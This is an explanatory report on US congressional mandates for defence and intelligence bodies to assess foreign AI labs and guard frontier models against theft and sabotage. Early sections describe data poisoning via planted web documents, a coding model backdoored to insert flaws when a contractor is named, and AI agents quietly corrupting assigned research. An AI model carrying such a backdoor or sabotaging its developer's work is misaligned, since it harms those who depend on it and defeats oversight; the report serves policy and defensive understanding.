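# Government bodies that assess foreign AI labs and the risk of sabotage to frontier models

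## Terms, bodies and how Congress creates a mandate

Governments increasingly treat the most capable artificial intelligence systems as a matter of national security. In the United States, Congress has told defence and intelligence agencies to follow the progress of AI developers abroad, keep certain foreign models off government networks, and help American developers guard their own systems against spies and saboteurs. Most of these instructions are in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), an annual law that sets defence policy and authorises military spending. *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026) reports that most of the AI legislation Congress has passed since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 has gone through this act. The version for fiscal year 2026 became law in December 2025 and runs to 1,259 pages. Its Division F is the year's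 Intelligence Authorization Act (IAA), the corresponding law for the intelligence agencies.

A mandate is a duty or power that a statute gives to a government body. It lasts until it expires or Congress changes it. Presidents also direct agencies by executive order, which a later president can revoke. Developers sometimes let officials test their models under voluntary agreements, which a company can leave.

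### Frontier models, weights and foreign labs

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. Its developer trains it by adjusting a very large set of numbers, the model weights, until the model performs well on text, code and other material. Producing the weights requires a large data centre and a great deal of money, but they can then be copied with only storage and a network connection. Anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's knowledge and can alter it, for example by training it to stop refusing requests for help with weapons.

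An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, as the Chinese company DeepSeek does. Nobody needs to steal such a model, but a user who downloads it also gets whatever the developer trained into it. A rival can also acquire some of a model's abilities without obtaining its weights, through distillation, which means training its own model on that model's outputs.

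States have two reasons to treat frontier models as security assets. One is that an adversary could misuse a stolen copy. Representative Harrigan's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), a proposal for the fiscal 2027 defence bill, lists the capabilities he thought mattered most to national security, including help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, advanced cyber operations, and research that produces more powerful AI. It would have the Defense Department define which systems would pose a grave threat in an adversary's hands, and look for lessons in how the Energy Department handles Restricted Data, the legal category for nuclear-weapon secrets. The other reason is that states may depend on the models themselves. Kraus reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has promised to put the leading models on every unclassified and classified network in his department.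 An attacker who corrupted one of those models could then affect the people who rely on it.

A foreign AI lab is a developer based in, or controlled from, a different country from the body that assesses it. OpenAI is therefore a foreign lab to an official in London or Canberra. Google DeepMind is a hard case for the British because its head office is in London but its owner is American. A foreign lab is not necessarily hostile. American statutes use the narrower term "covered nation" for a country whose products they restrict. In the AI provisions of the 2026 defence act, the covered nations are China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, so a French developer is foreign to an American agency but does not come from a covered nation.

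### What sabotage can mean

Sabotage of a model is deliberate and usually hidden damage to the model or to the data, software, people or computers it depends on. In debates about foreign labs, the word covers three situations.

A foreign actor may damage a domestic lab's model through data poisoning, which means planting material in training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. For example, an intelligence service could put false technical documents on public websites, expecting an American lab to collect them as training data, so that the model gives bad advice on a chosen subject. Congress was concerned with attacks on American developers when, in section 6601 of the 2026 act, it ordered guidance against "theft or sabotage" by nation-state adversaries.

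A foreign lab may instead supply a model with harmful behaviour built in, which the customer then installs without any break-in. Hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger is called a backdoor. For example, a coding model might write sound software until a prompt mentions a particular military contractor, and then insert a flaw that its makers know how to exploit. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Joint Explanatory Statement to Accompany the Intelligence Authorization Act* for fiscal 2026 addresses the quality of supplied models but does not name backdoors. In it, the congressional intelligence committees say that agencies should try to examine the training data, labelling methods and weights of any AI system they consider adopting.

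Finally, a state may disrupt a rival's AI programme as a matter of policy, for instance by ordering a cyberattack on the data centre where the rival is training its next model. An agency that assesses foreign labs could then help choose targets. Harrigan's proposal comes close to this, since it would set up a team of analysts to find weaknesses in adversaries' AI systems that the United States could exploit to keep its military advantage. However, finding a weakness is different from ordering its use, and the passage concerns military advantage rather than the training of commercial models.

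Evidence about one of these situations rarely settles questions about another. If a Chinese model passes every test for backdoors, an analyst still does not know whether Chinese hackers have broken into an American lab's network.

AI developers also use "sabotage" for harmful acts by a model itself, such as an AI agent quietly corrupting the research its developer assigned it. This is a separate problem of whether training gave the model the aims its developer intended, and it arises even when no foreign state is involved. The two can be hard to tell apart from the outside, because flawed code looks the same whether an attacker or an accident of training caused it.

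### The American bodies

Five bodies recur in the statutes and the assessments. Two of them are both military and intelligence agencies, so the five cannot be divided cleanly into military, intelligence and civilian bodies.

The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO) leads the Defense Department's work on AI. The office is part of the military establishment but does not collect intelligence, and Harrigan accordingly wanted its analysts to work with the intelligence agencies so that they would see classified reporting in time. (The present administration also calls the department the Department of War. The statutes in force keep the older name.)

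The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) studies foreign armed forces and their technology for commanders and defence planners. It belongs to both the Defense Department and the intelligence community, the group of agencies that gather and analyse secret information for the government. The National Security Agency (NSA), which also belongs to both, intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. Its AI Security Center works on the security of AI systems, and Congress wrote the center into law in the fiscal 2025 defence act.

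The Director of National Intelligence (DNI) oversees the intelligence community from outside the Defense Department and sets common rules for its members. For example, in section 6604 of the 2026 act, Congress ordered the DNI to set guidelines for removing DeepSeek from intelligence systems.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, is the civilian body on the list. It tests AI models and deals with American developers largely through voluntary agreements. Because it is not a military or intelligence agency, it can work more openly with companies and publish more of its findings.

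### From committee text to law

A mandate for any of these bodies usually begins in a committee. The House and Senate armed services committees each write a defence bill after the president sends his budget request, then debate and amend the draft in a session called a markup. The Senate committee holds most of its markups in private. The intelligence committees write the IAA. At this stage a provision is only a proposal, even if the committee approved it by a large majority.

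Each armed services committee also typically publishes a report on its bill, and much of what looks like a mandate is found there. The nonpartisan Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) on navigating the act distinguishes directive report language, in which the committee tells a named official to do something by a given date, from passages that only record the committee's opinions or concerns. Directive language is not legally binding, but agency officials generally treat it as an order from Congress and respond to it. They have good reason to, since the same committees will write next year's bill.

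Report language also has an advantage over bill text because members cannot amend it on the floor and it need not survive the final negotiation between the chambers. The Association of Old Crows' *Senate Moves FY 2027 NDAA Forward Amid Larger Uncertainty* (2026) gives an example from electronic warfare, the association's field. Both chambers had included a direction to the Defense Department to survey its training courses, so supporters no longer had to worry about the final negotiation.

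Floor amendments come next. In the House, the Rules Committee decides which amendments members may offer, and it allowed 320 for the fiscal 2027 bill, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). For example, Harrigan's proposed amendment, dated June 16, 2026, would create a new initiative on advanced AI under the CDAO and require standing analysis of Chinese progress and several annual reports. Such an amendment has no force unless the committee allows it, the House adopts it, and the Senate accepts it.

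The House and the Senate must pass identical text before a bill can go to the president. Traditionally, a conference committee of members from both chambers settles the differences. In recent years, the leaders of the two armed services committees have more often settled them by negotiating directly, as they did for the fiscal 2026 act. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA* (2026) traces that act's passage step by step. The House passed its bill in September 2025 by 231 votes to 196, and the Senate passed its own in October by 77 to 20. The negotiators released a joint text on December 8. The House approved it on December 10, the Senate accepted it without changes on December 17, and the president signed it on December 18, ten days after the final wording became public.

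Much can change in that negotiation. An earlier version of the 2026 act defined artificial general intelligence, roughly as AI that could match or exceed human intelligence at most mental tasks. Kraus points out that the enacted text uses the term without defining it, so the officials who must plan for such systems have to decide for themselves what counts as one. Negotiators can also drop whole measures. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that in 2025 the chipmaker Nvidia, with White House backing, successfully lobbied to remove the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers first claim on advanced AI chips before any sale to China.

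Even in a signed statute, how much an official must do depends on the verb. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes section 1532 as prohibiting the Defense Department from using AI from DeepSeek, from the related firm High Flyer and from covered nations generally. Kraus reads the section more narrowly. He says Congress banned models from DeepSeek and from companies linked to its funder, but told the secretary only to consider issuing guidance on other companies based in adversary nations. The secretary could consider it and decide to issue none. Kraus's account is the safer guide to what the department must do, because it separates two instructions that the shorter summary combines.

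### The explanatory statement and the classified part

Negotiators publish an explanatory statement with the final text. It explains what they agreed, including what happened to provisions that one chamber passed but the final act lacks. It can also contain directions to agencies. In the statement on the fiscal 2026 IAA, the Senate Intelligence Committee and its House counterpart adopted all the directions in their two earlier committee reports and added that the executive branch "shall comply" with them. This gives the reports more weight than they would have alone. But because those words are in the statement and not in the Act, an agency that ignored the directions would be defying the committees rather than breaking a statute.

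Section 6102 incorporates the IAA's classified schedule of spending into the Act, so the schedule has the status of law although the public cannot read it. A classified annex describes the committees' intentions in more detail. The published text is therefore only part of an intelligence body's mandate, and an outsider who finds no public order to study a particular foreign lab cannot conclude that none exists.

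Agencies do not always carry out binding law, either. In the fiscal 2025 IAA, Congress required the DNI and the defence secretary to set up a working group on the lessons of the war in Ukraine. A year later the committees complained that the group did not exist and that the intelligence agencies had not answered repeated inquiries. They ordered it again, with a 30-day deadline.

### Why an authorised task may go unfunded

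The NDAA authorises activities and recommends amounts, but it gives agencies no money to spend, or "budget authority" in the terms of the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) on the NDAA process. Other committees write the separate appropriations laws that provide it. Congress can therefore create a duty in the NDAA without funding it.

Sometimes the authorising law does not even name a sum. Section 1535 of the 2026 act created the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, a group of senior defence officials whose tasks include assessing how far adversaries might get with advanced AI. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, note that Congress gave it no dedicated staff or budget, so the department must find both from what it already has. They expect the committee's busy members to be tempted to pass the work down to subordinates with less authority.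 As of June 30, 2026, they had found no public sign of whether the department had met the April 1 deadline for setting the committee up. The department had no duty to announce it, so it may still have met the deadline. For a neighbouring provision, on assessing the models that the department itself uses, Congress did require a briefing within 30 days of each major milestone, which makes neglect easier to spot.

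Late appropriations can also hold up a new team for studying foreign labs. When Congress has not passed appropriations by the start of the fiscal year on October 1, it usually passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap that broadly extends the previous year's spending and generally keeps the Defense Department from starting new programmes. A new team has no previous spending to extend. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* records that fiscal 2025 was the first full year in the military's history spent under such a resolution.

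At the start of December 2026, Congress had finished neither the defence bill nor the funding for fiscal 2027. The House had passed its defence bill, H.R. 8800, in July by 216 votes to 212. The Senate committee had reported its own, S. 4784, but a motion to open debate on it failed. Staff began merging the two texts in September anyway, according to *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), a Holland & Knight analysis published by The Legal 500. The law firm judged enactment likely, and Eastland reported that the negotiated text could appear within days. No provision in either bill is law until the president signs the merged text or Congress overrides his veto. So far, the House has approved the provisions in H.R. 8800, but those found only in S. 4784 have been approved just by a committee. Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’* reported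 that the chambers had not yet agreed on overall spending totals, with the current stopgap due to run out on December 11.

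## The Pentagon's mandates to assess foreign AI programmes

The Defense Department's clearest public duty to assess foreign AI programmes is in section 1535 of the 2026 defence act, which created the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, reproduces the text in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025). AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025) reproduces a neighbouring section, which set up a team to assess AI models for the department's own use.

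Two House Republicans have proposed broader mandates. Moolenaar's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-8* (2025) proposed a ten-year study of advanced AI with detailed questions about China. In June 2026 Harrigan proposed a permanent team of analysts under the CDAO.

| | Section 1535 | Section 1533 | Moolenaar | Harrigan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Law | Law | Proposal for the 2026 bill | Proposal for the 2027 bill |
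| Who assesses | Steering committee of senior officials | Team led by the CDAO | Office chosen by the defence secretary | Analytical cell under the CDAO |
| Subject | Adversaries' use and pursuit of advanced AI | Models the department uses or may use | China's progress in advanced AI | AI programmes of China and other designated adversaries |
| Main dates | Report by January 31, 2027 | Framework by June 1, 2027; assessments by January 1, 2028 | First report 90 days after enactment, then every 180 days | First report 180 days after enactment; classified assessments at least yearly |
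| Readers | Armed services and appropriations committees; the public | The same committees, by briefing | Armed services committees | Armed services committees |
| Secrecy | Unclassified, with an optional classified annex | Not specified | Not specified | Classified assessments, database and annex |
| End date | December 31, 2027 | December 31, 2030 | Ten years after enactment | None |

### What the steering committee must study

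Congress gave the committee six responsibilities, two of which concern adversaries. One is to assess the "possible technological, operational, and doctrinal trajectories" of adversaries in using AI, including any attempt to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). This means estimating what systems an adversary could build, how its forces would use them, and how those systems would change its plans for fighting. For example, the committee might estimate when the Chinese military could coordinate large groups of drones without human pilots, and what its commanders would then do differently. The other responsibility is to analyse the threats from adversaries' use of advanced AI and develop options for defending against them.

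The committee also has a more general duty to forecast the development of AI models and their supporting technologies, including frontier models, new chip designs and neuromorphic computing (hardware modelled on the brain). Congress did not limit the forecast to American work, so it may also cover foreign labs. If a Chinese lab found a way to train strong models on weaker chips, for example, the committee would have reason to discuss it in the forecast even if no army had used the result.

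However, Congress did not name any adversary in the section. Basumallik and colleagues think it probably had China mainly in mind. Congress also did not mention AI developers, the security of their model weights, or sabotage. The committee could therefore meet its duty by describing how the People's Liberation Army might use AI, without examining DeepSeek or any other developer. The NSA's AI Security Center is responsible for helping American labs guard against sabotage.

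How the committee defines AGI will also affect its work. Jon Harper's DefenseScoop news report on the negotiated bill, *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence*, uses IBM's definition, under which AGI could match or exceed human mental abilities at any task. Under that definition, a lab that builds a system that excels at hacking but can do little else is not pursuing AGI, so the committee would have to consider the system under its broader duty on advanced AI. LegiPlex's *US Federal Senate Bill SB2604* (2025) records a separate bill from July 2025 that would have called the body the Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee, a more specific name than the one enacted.

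The deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the military's second-ranking officer, co-chair the committee. Its members also include the deputy heads of the armed services and the National Guard Bureau, the CDAO, and the under secretaries for acquisition, research, intelligence and finance. Congress did not list the heads of the DIA or the NSA, but the defence secretary can add them because he may appoint representatives from any part of the department. That power does not extend to the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), the DNI's office or CAISI, so the committee would have to ask for their help. The secretary may also appoint people from defence innovation centres, which are the committee's most obvious route to outside AI researchers because they can work with companies and universities.

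### Moolenaar's questions about China

Moolenaar's amendment, dated August 25, 2025, was much more specific. The defence secretary would have chosen a lead office and, in consultation with the DNI, monitored China's progress in advanced AI. The study would have had to cover:

- China's overall effort, including its progress relative to American organisations, its attempts to develop or acquire advanced systems, its efforts to prevent loss of control over them, and the attitudes of the Communist Party and other influential people towards AI risks and safety;
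- the main organisations leading the work;
- the researchers most essential to it;
- the data centres, energy infrastructure and other resources most critical to it, including planned data centres;
- the best methods of detecting advanced AI development in China, and of judging whether its capabilities pose significant risks to American security;
- the best methods of disrupting Chinese projects, with their efficacy and limitations;
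- Chinese efforts to obtain chips, research findings and knowledge about training and running models from organisations in the United States and elsewhere;
- how the two countries compare in understanding and reducing security risks from advanced AI, including what leading researchers and policymakers in each think about uncontrolled or misaligned systems (those whose aims differ from what their developers intended).

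The list does not include how well Chinese labs protect their models from theft. The closest item is the comparison of security risks, which concerns risks from advanced AI systems. An official could interpret it broadly enough to cover a lab's defences, since a stolen model is one source of such risks, but Moolenaar's own example suggests he had misaligned systems in mind. The study would have compared the two countries on safety, but his separate clause on theft covered only American developers. Under that clause, the office would have assessed how well the leading ones could protect their systems, weights and key insights from China and other well-resourced adversaries.

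This gap is significant because a criminal group or another state could steal a dangerous unreleased model from a poorly defended Chinese lab. American officials would want to know about that risk even if the lab had no hostile intentions.

The amendment's clause on disruption would cover hacking a training run or damaging a data centre, although the amendment does not contain the word "sabotage". The clause would also cover milder measures, such as restricting chip exports or hiring away researchers. Moolenaar asked only for a study of these methods, so the amendment would not have authorised anyone to use them.

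The clause looks like a step towards a target list when read alongside the demands for a list of essential researchers and critical data centres. But analysts need much of the same information for ordinary forecasting. For example, they can use a lab's planned data centres to estimate how large a model it could train in two years. Chinese officials might not believe that forecasting was the purpose.

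Moolenaar also set a lower threshold than AGI. He defined advanced AI to include any system at the frontier of performance, such as one that matches human experts in a key area like cyber offence or military strategy. His study would have covered the hacking system in the earlier example.

Section 1535 includes a general question about adversaries' pursuit of AGI and leaves the committee to decide how much detail to provide. Neither it nor section 1533 contains any of his questions about researchers, data centres, detection or disruption. Basumallik and colleagues do not describe a study of these questions among the five AI provisions of the final act that they single out as particularly important.

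### Whether section 1533 reaches foreign models

Section 1533 covers foreign models only if the Defense Department uses them or is considering using them. The CDAO's team must write a standard framework for assessing models now in use and guidelines for evaluating those the department might use in future. The section does not mention foreign developers, and a model's country of origin does not affect whether it is covered. The guidelines would apply to a French company's model that the Air Force wanted to buy, but not to a powerful Chinese model that nobody in the department had proposed to use. Because section 1532 bans DeepSeek's models from the department, the team will probably spend most of its time on American products.

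The framework could still expose problems that originate abroad. It must include testing procedures, security requirements and rules on documenting how a model was developed. Good documentation might show that an American product is an altered version of a Chinese open-weight model, although Congress left the team to decide what developers must disclose. The framework must also let the department use other federal agencies' assessments, so the team could rely on a CAISI test of a foreign model instead of repeating it.

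Congress required an assessment only for "major" systems. These have at least 500 users a year in the department, support its operations or other functions, and are tied to an information system whose compromise would cause serious harm. Systems used solely for research or testing are exempt. Basumallik and colleagues object that the most powerful systems may have few users and so could escape the requirement. The research exemption would also apply to a Chinese model that a military laboratory ran on an isolated computer to study it. The team may choose to assess such systems, but Congress did not clearly require it to.

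The advocacy group ARI, which claims credit for helping the section survive the final negotiation, argues in *five ai policy wins in the ndaa* that the section gives oversight of military AI a lasting institutional basis. The text partly supports this, since the secretary must choose a successor before the team closes in 2030 and report on the successor's work for three more years. The timetable is a weakness, however. Basumallik and colleagues point out that developers release new frontier models many times a year, while the department has until January 2028 to complete its assessments.

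### Harrigan's analytical cell

Harrigan's amendment would add an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" to section 238 of the fiscal 2019 defence act, which covers the department's AI work. It would also require the CDAO to set up a dedicated cell to continuously monitor China and any other adversary the secretary designates.

At least once a year, the cell would write classified assessments of adversaries' military AI, including its use in autonomous weapons, command and control, intelligence analysis, cyber operations, electronic warfare and information operations. It would also keep a classified database of Chinese military AI programmes, listing the people and institutions behind them, the suppliers they depend on, and estimates of when they will reach particular capabilities. For example, an entry might record that a university laboratory writes the software for a drone programme, gets its chips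 through a single trading company, and will probably have a working system by 2029.

The cell would judge whether American technology controls are holding adversaries back and recommend changes. The CDAO would coordinate this work with the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls. Officials who run a control have an incentive to conclude that it works, so a second opinion from another department could be useful. It could soon matter more, since Eastland reports that congressional leaders have agreed to add three measures to the 2027 defence bill that would restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment.

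The department would look for exploitable weaknesses in adversary systems. With help from its research agency, DARPA, it would also run a classified research programme on countermeasures to military uses of AI, such as autonomous weapons and AI-directed cyber operations. Unlike Moolenaar, Harrigan does not ask for methods of disrupting AI development at a Chinese lab. He also does not ask how well foreign labs guard their weights.

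It is also unclear how much the cell would study commercial labs. Harrigan's text refers to adversaries' progress in "developing artificial general intelligence and advanced artificial intelligence capabilities for military and intelligence applications". If "for military and intelligence applications" applies only to advanced AI, the cell would have to follow every Chinese company trying to build AGI. If it also applies to AGI, the cell could ignore a company with no military or intelligence customers. Congress could remove the ambiguity by naming commercial developers in the text.

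Harrigan is more helpful on definitions. He describes AGI as systems that match or exceed human experts across a wide variety of domains, and he proposes that the department define several tiers of it so that intelligence collectors know what to look for. For example, one tier might begin when a model can carry out AI research with little human help, and agencies could then search for signs that a Chinese lab had reached it.

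The House Armed Services Committee had approved its bill on June 4, twelve days before the date on Harrigan's amendment, so he was seeking a vote on the House floor. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* does not list the amendment among the bill's main technology measures, which leaves open whether the Rules Committee allowed a vote on it and whether the House adopted it. Without evidence that the House adopted it, the amendment is best treated as a proposal.

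### Other duties in the fiscal 2027 bills

MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup* highlights a programme in the House bill, H.R. 8800, for reporting incidents and vulnerabilities in the Pentagon's own AI systems. If a technician found a backdoor in a foreign model that the department had bought, officials could use the programme to record the problem and track the repair, but the programme would not require them to study the developer or test its other models. The article also describes a framework in the committee's version of the bill for approving and installing AI models more quickly.

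The Senate committee's bill, S. 4784, has a similar emphasis. According to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*, the bill would have the department build a common system for deploying AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with limited supervision.

None of this amounts to a duty to assess foreign labs. But news summaries omit most of a defence bill, so either committee draft could still contain such a duty. Basumallik and colleagues list adversaries' AI capabilities among the subjects of the two drafts, but they do not say what the drafts would require, which could be anything from a single briefing to a permanent office.

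If the defence bill is not law when a new Congress convenes in January, it will lapse, and supporters of Harrigan's cell will have to propose the cell again.

### What the bodies have delivered

Neither the steering committee nor the model assessment team was required to publish a report by December 2026. The department had to create the committee by April 1 and the team by June 1. Basumallik and colleagues had found no public sign of the committee by the end of June. If the department created the team on time, it had to brief the defence committees by about July 1, but it can give such briefings in private.

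The law assigns roles to offices rather than to named people. The CDAO sits on the committee and leads the team. In January 2026 the War Department announced that Cameron Stanley, an Air Force veteran who had recently worked in the private sector, would be the next CDAO. His appointment does not show that either body has met.

Basumallik and colleagues report that in March, Senator Jim Banks tried to speed things up by asking Defense Secretary Hegseth for a staff briefing within 60 days on the plans for the committee. Banks also suggested topics related to competition with China. They consider this encouraging, because the committee could easily become a formality. Its procedural duties are to meet every three months and deliver one report, so it may have met only three or four times when the report is due.

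The report will go to a new Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports Democratic majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate from January. Banks, a Republican, will be in the minority. Holland & Knight, in an analysis published by The Legal 500, expects large changes in the leadership of the defence committees and notes that Democrats have promised intense oversight of the Pentagon. New chairs might press the department if the report is late or thin, but they might also give priority to Iran and military contracts. Their interest will matter because the steering committee continues for eleven months after the deadline but does not have to send Congress anything more in writing.

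### Arguments over the design

The department has tried senior AI committees before. FedScoop's *Pentagon elevates key AI governance body* describes how a four-star council replaced a three-star steering group that had mainly given advice. Greg Allen, a former official in the department's earlier AI office, asked which issues the new council would decide and which it would only advise on. Congress left the same question open in section 1535, which lets the committee formulate policy and develop strategy but does not expressly empower it to give orders. The best argument for choosing the committee's members is that they have power in their own offices. For example, the comptroller can look for money to follow up a finding about China, and the service vice chiefs can press for changes in training. Basumallik and colleagues note that the department has used similar committees to spur action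 on software modernisation and autonomous systems.

Overlap with the intelligence agencies is a more serious problem for Harrigan's cell. The DIA already studies foreign military technology, and the cell would depend on the DIA, the NSA and the CIA for classified reporting. A second group of analysts could compete with these agencies for scarce specialists and send commanders contradictory estimates. The contents list of U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) also includes an intelligence mission manager for China and a section on identifying organisations that support the People's Liberation Army, each of which could duplicate some of the cell's work.

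But the same list also supports the case for the cell. Congress called for a National Intelligence Estimate, a formal joint judgement by the intelligence agencies, on China's advances in biotechnology, but no section title in the act's intelligence division mentions one on Chinese AI. The agencies may well be studying the subject on their own initiative or under classified instructions, but Harrigan's amendment would make one official publicly responsible for an annual assessment. It would require the cell to coordinate with the agencies, though it does not settle whose estimate prevails if the cell and the DIA disagree.

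A newer body may compete with the steering committee for the time of some defence staff. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* reports that a White House task force under DNI Jay Clayton met for the first time in October 2026 and planned a study of AI risks. Emil Michael, the Defense Department's technology lead, heads its work on how AI labs should warn the government about hacks and other incidents. That is a different subject from foreign progress, but the two schedules overlap. The White House established the task force for 120 days, which end in mid-February, about two weeks after the steering committee's report is due.

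Harrigan's choice of the CDAO to run the cell is also open to question. According to the War Department, Hegseth gave Stanley's office 30 days to define measures of how quickly the department deploys AI, and required it to report at least monthly after that. An office that its superiors judge on speed has little reason to assign its best people to watching China. Hegseth also created a team that can waive requirements not set by statute, which is a good reason to put an assessment duty into law. However, the CDAO's staff work with AI systems, so they may be better placed than a general intelligence analyst to judge whether a Chinese lab's claim to have cut its training costs is plausible.

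Such a body will need staff who understand AI research, because an analyst can count a lab's chips without knowing whether its new training method is important. Congress set no technical standard for the steering committee's members, nor did Moolenaar for his lead office. Harrigan would require at least half the technical staff to have graduate education or equivalent experience in AI or a closely related field. The cell would also need experts on Chinese military modernisation and on intelligence analysis. An annual report on vacancies, departures and pay would show Congress whether the department was failing to recruit them.

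Harrigan's amendment would also let the cell's staff spend at least 90 days at leading AI companies. This would keep their knowledge current, which is difficult from inside a government office. But the export controls on which the cell would advise would help or hurt some of those companies, and analysts might adopt their hosts' views or hope to work for them later. The amendment contains no specific safeguard against this.

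Secrecy makes mistakes harder to find. Suppose the cell overestimated a Chinese lab's progress because it misunderstood a technical paper. Academics who use the lab's published models might recognise the error at once, but they would never see the estimate. Members of Congress would receive a classified annex, but few could evaluate its technical claims without expert help. Harrigan would make the CDAO report against measurable benchmarks for carrying out its duties, but he does not require anyone to compare its past forecasts with what later happened.

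The department has good reasons to classify some of the work. A published database of key people and suppliers could expose the sources behind it, and adversaries would fix any weakness in their systems that they learned about. But much of the evidence about AI labs is less sensitive. For instance, anyone can download and test an open-weight model, so the department could publish its judgement of the model's abilities without revealing how it gathers intelligence.

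Section 1535 allows this division, since the deputy secretary must publish the unclassified part of the committee's report and may put the rest in an annex. But Congress did not specify how much detail on adversaries the public part must contain, so the department could publish a few general paragraphs about China and keep all its conclusions about particular labs in the annex.

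## The NSA's mandate against theft and sabotage of frontier models

The NSA's AI Security Center is responsible for helping American labs keep out spies and saboteurs. Congress has told the Center to write security advice but has given it no power over AI companies. In 2026 senators proposed a bill that would have the Center pass secret warnings to developers, and two others that would make the Pentagon's AI suppliers report break-ins and tampering.

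### From an NSA office to a statutory body

General Paul Nakasone, then the NSA's director, announced the AI Security Center in September 2023. He wanted the country to understand the weaknesses of AI systems and the foreign intelligence threats to them. According to Breaking Defense's *NSA chief announces new AI Security Center*, he also wanted to ensure that "malicious foreign actors can't steal America's innovative AI capabilities". Theft from American developers was therefore one of the Center's concerns before Congress passed any law about it.

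The NSA put the Center inside its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, the office that works with private companies on network defence. Federal News Network's *Here are the key tech workforce provisions in the 2025 intel* (2024) reports that the Center published its first unclassified guidance in 2024, on deploying AI systems securely. Such guidance helps organisations run finished models safely, but labs also have to protect models during the months of training, when an attacker could alter the data or copy the weights. Officials told reporters that they wanted to build relationships with leading AI companies to prevent foreign states from tampering with the companies' models or stealing their advances.

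At that stage the NSA could have closed the Center at any time. Congress then barred the agency from closing it for at least three years, in section 6504 of the fiscal 2025 intelligence act. That protection could lapse as early as the end of 2027.

AGORA's *Establishment of Artificial Intelligence Security Center* describes two advisory functions in section 6504. The Center must develop guidance on preventing or limiting "counter-artificial intelligence" techniques, which are methods of attacking, deceiving or extracting information from AI systems. It must also promote secure AI adoption among the managers of national security systems and the companies that supply the military.

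The Senate's draft included a research test-bed where qualified researchers could work with companies' proprietary models, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Artificial Intelligence Security Center* (2024). Congress left the test-bed out of the final act, and senators are now trying to add it.

### The guidance Congress ordered in section 6601

A year later, in section 6601 of the 2026 defence act, the U.S. Congress told the Center to develop guidance on defending AI technologies from theft by nation-state adversaries. For this guidance, the NSA's director must identify:

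- vulnerabilities in advanced AI, with a focus on cybersecurity risks and on the problems unique to protecting it from theft or sabotage by such adversaries;
- the parts of the AI supply chain, or of a system's development and use, that would help an adversary advance its own AI if it gained access to them, or would let it compromise AI systems;
- strategies for protecting AI from nation-state cyber threats, detecting and responding to attacks, and recovering from them.

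Sabotage is less prominent in the section than theft. The sentence that creates the Center's new function mentions only theft, and the word "sabotage" appears once, in the first item. The second item also covers sabotage, since it refers to attacks on the "confidentiality, integrity, or availability" of AI systems. Integrity here means that nobody has changed a system without permission, so data poisoning is an attack on it. The NSA could still comply by issuing guidance that was mostly about theft. This would leave labs short of advice on sabotage, which requires different defences. Strict limits on who can copy the weights make theft harder, but they don't stop a lab from collecting a false document from a public website.

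The second item also requires some knowledge of foreign labs. If Chinese developers have plenty of data but lack an efficient training method that an American lab keeps secret, the guidance should prioritize protecting the method over protecting the data. NSA staff can set such priorities only if they know what foreign labs still lack, so the Center depends on the kind of assessment that the DIA or Harrigan's proposed cell would produce.

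Congress did not define "advanced" AI in section 6601. It set no threshold of computing power or ability and named no companies, so the NSA can decide which models deserve the most attention. It also did not restrict the guidance to American technology or American readers. The director must publish the guidance and share it, in unclassified or classified form, with whichever agencies, research bodies and companies he considers appropriate, so he could send it to a British lab. A small American developer whose staff have no security clearances would receive only an unclassified version.

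No lab has to follow the guidance. Section 6601 imposes duties only on the NSA's director and provides for no inspections, certificates or penalties for companies. The guidance could become binding if a government customer wrote it into a contract. Congress took this approach in section 1513 of the same act, which has the Defense Department draw up security requirements for the AI it buys and apply them through its contracts.

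Congress also set no deadline for the guidance, though it gave the DNI 60 days to write the first rules for removing DeepSeek from intelligence systems. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Explanatory Statement on the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* contains no directions on section 6601. The NSA can therefore take its time without breaking any rule, and the public cannot measure its progress from unclassified documents alone.

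The director may work with other agencies, researchers and companies on the guidance, and may provide computing resources for this, but he does not have to consult anyone. ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan Senate Bill Seeks Enhanced Protection for Sensitive AI Systems* describes a similar bill from Senators Todd Young and Mark Kelly. PYMNTS reports that this bill would direct the NSA to consult outside experts, national laboratories, federally funded research centres and other agencies. A duty to consult would be useful because the NSA knows how foreign intelligence services break into networks but would have to learn from the people who train frontier models which of their steps nobody checks.

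### The proposed pilot for sharing intelligence

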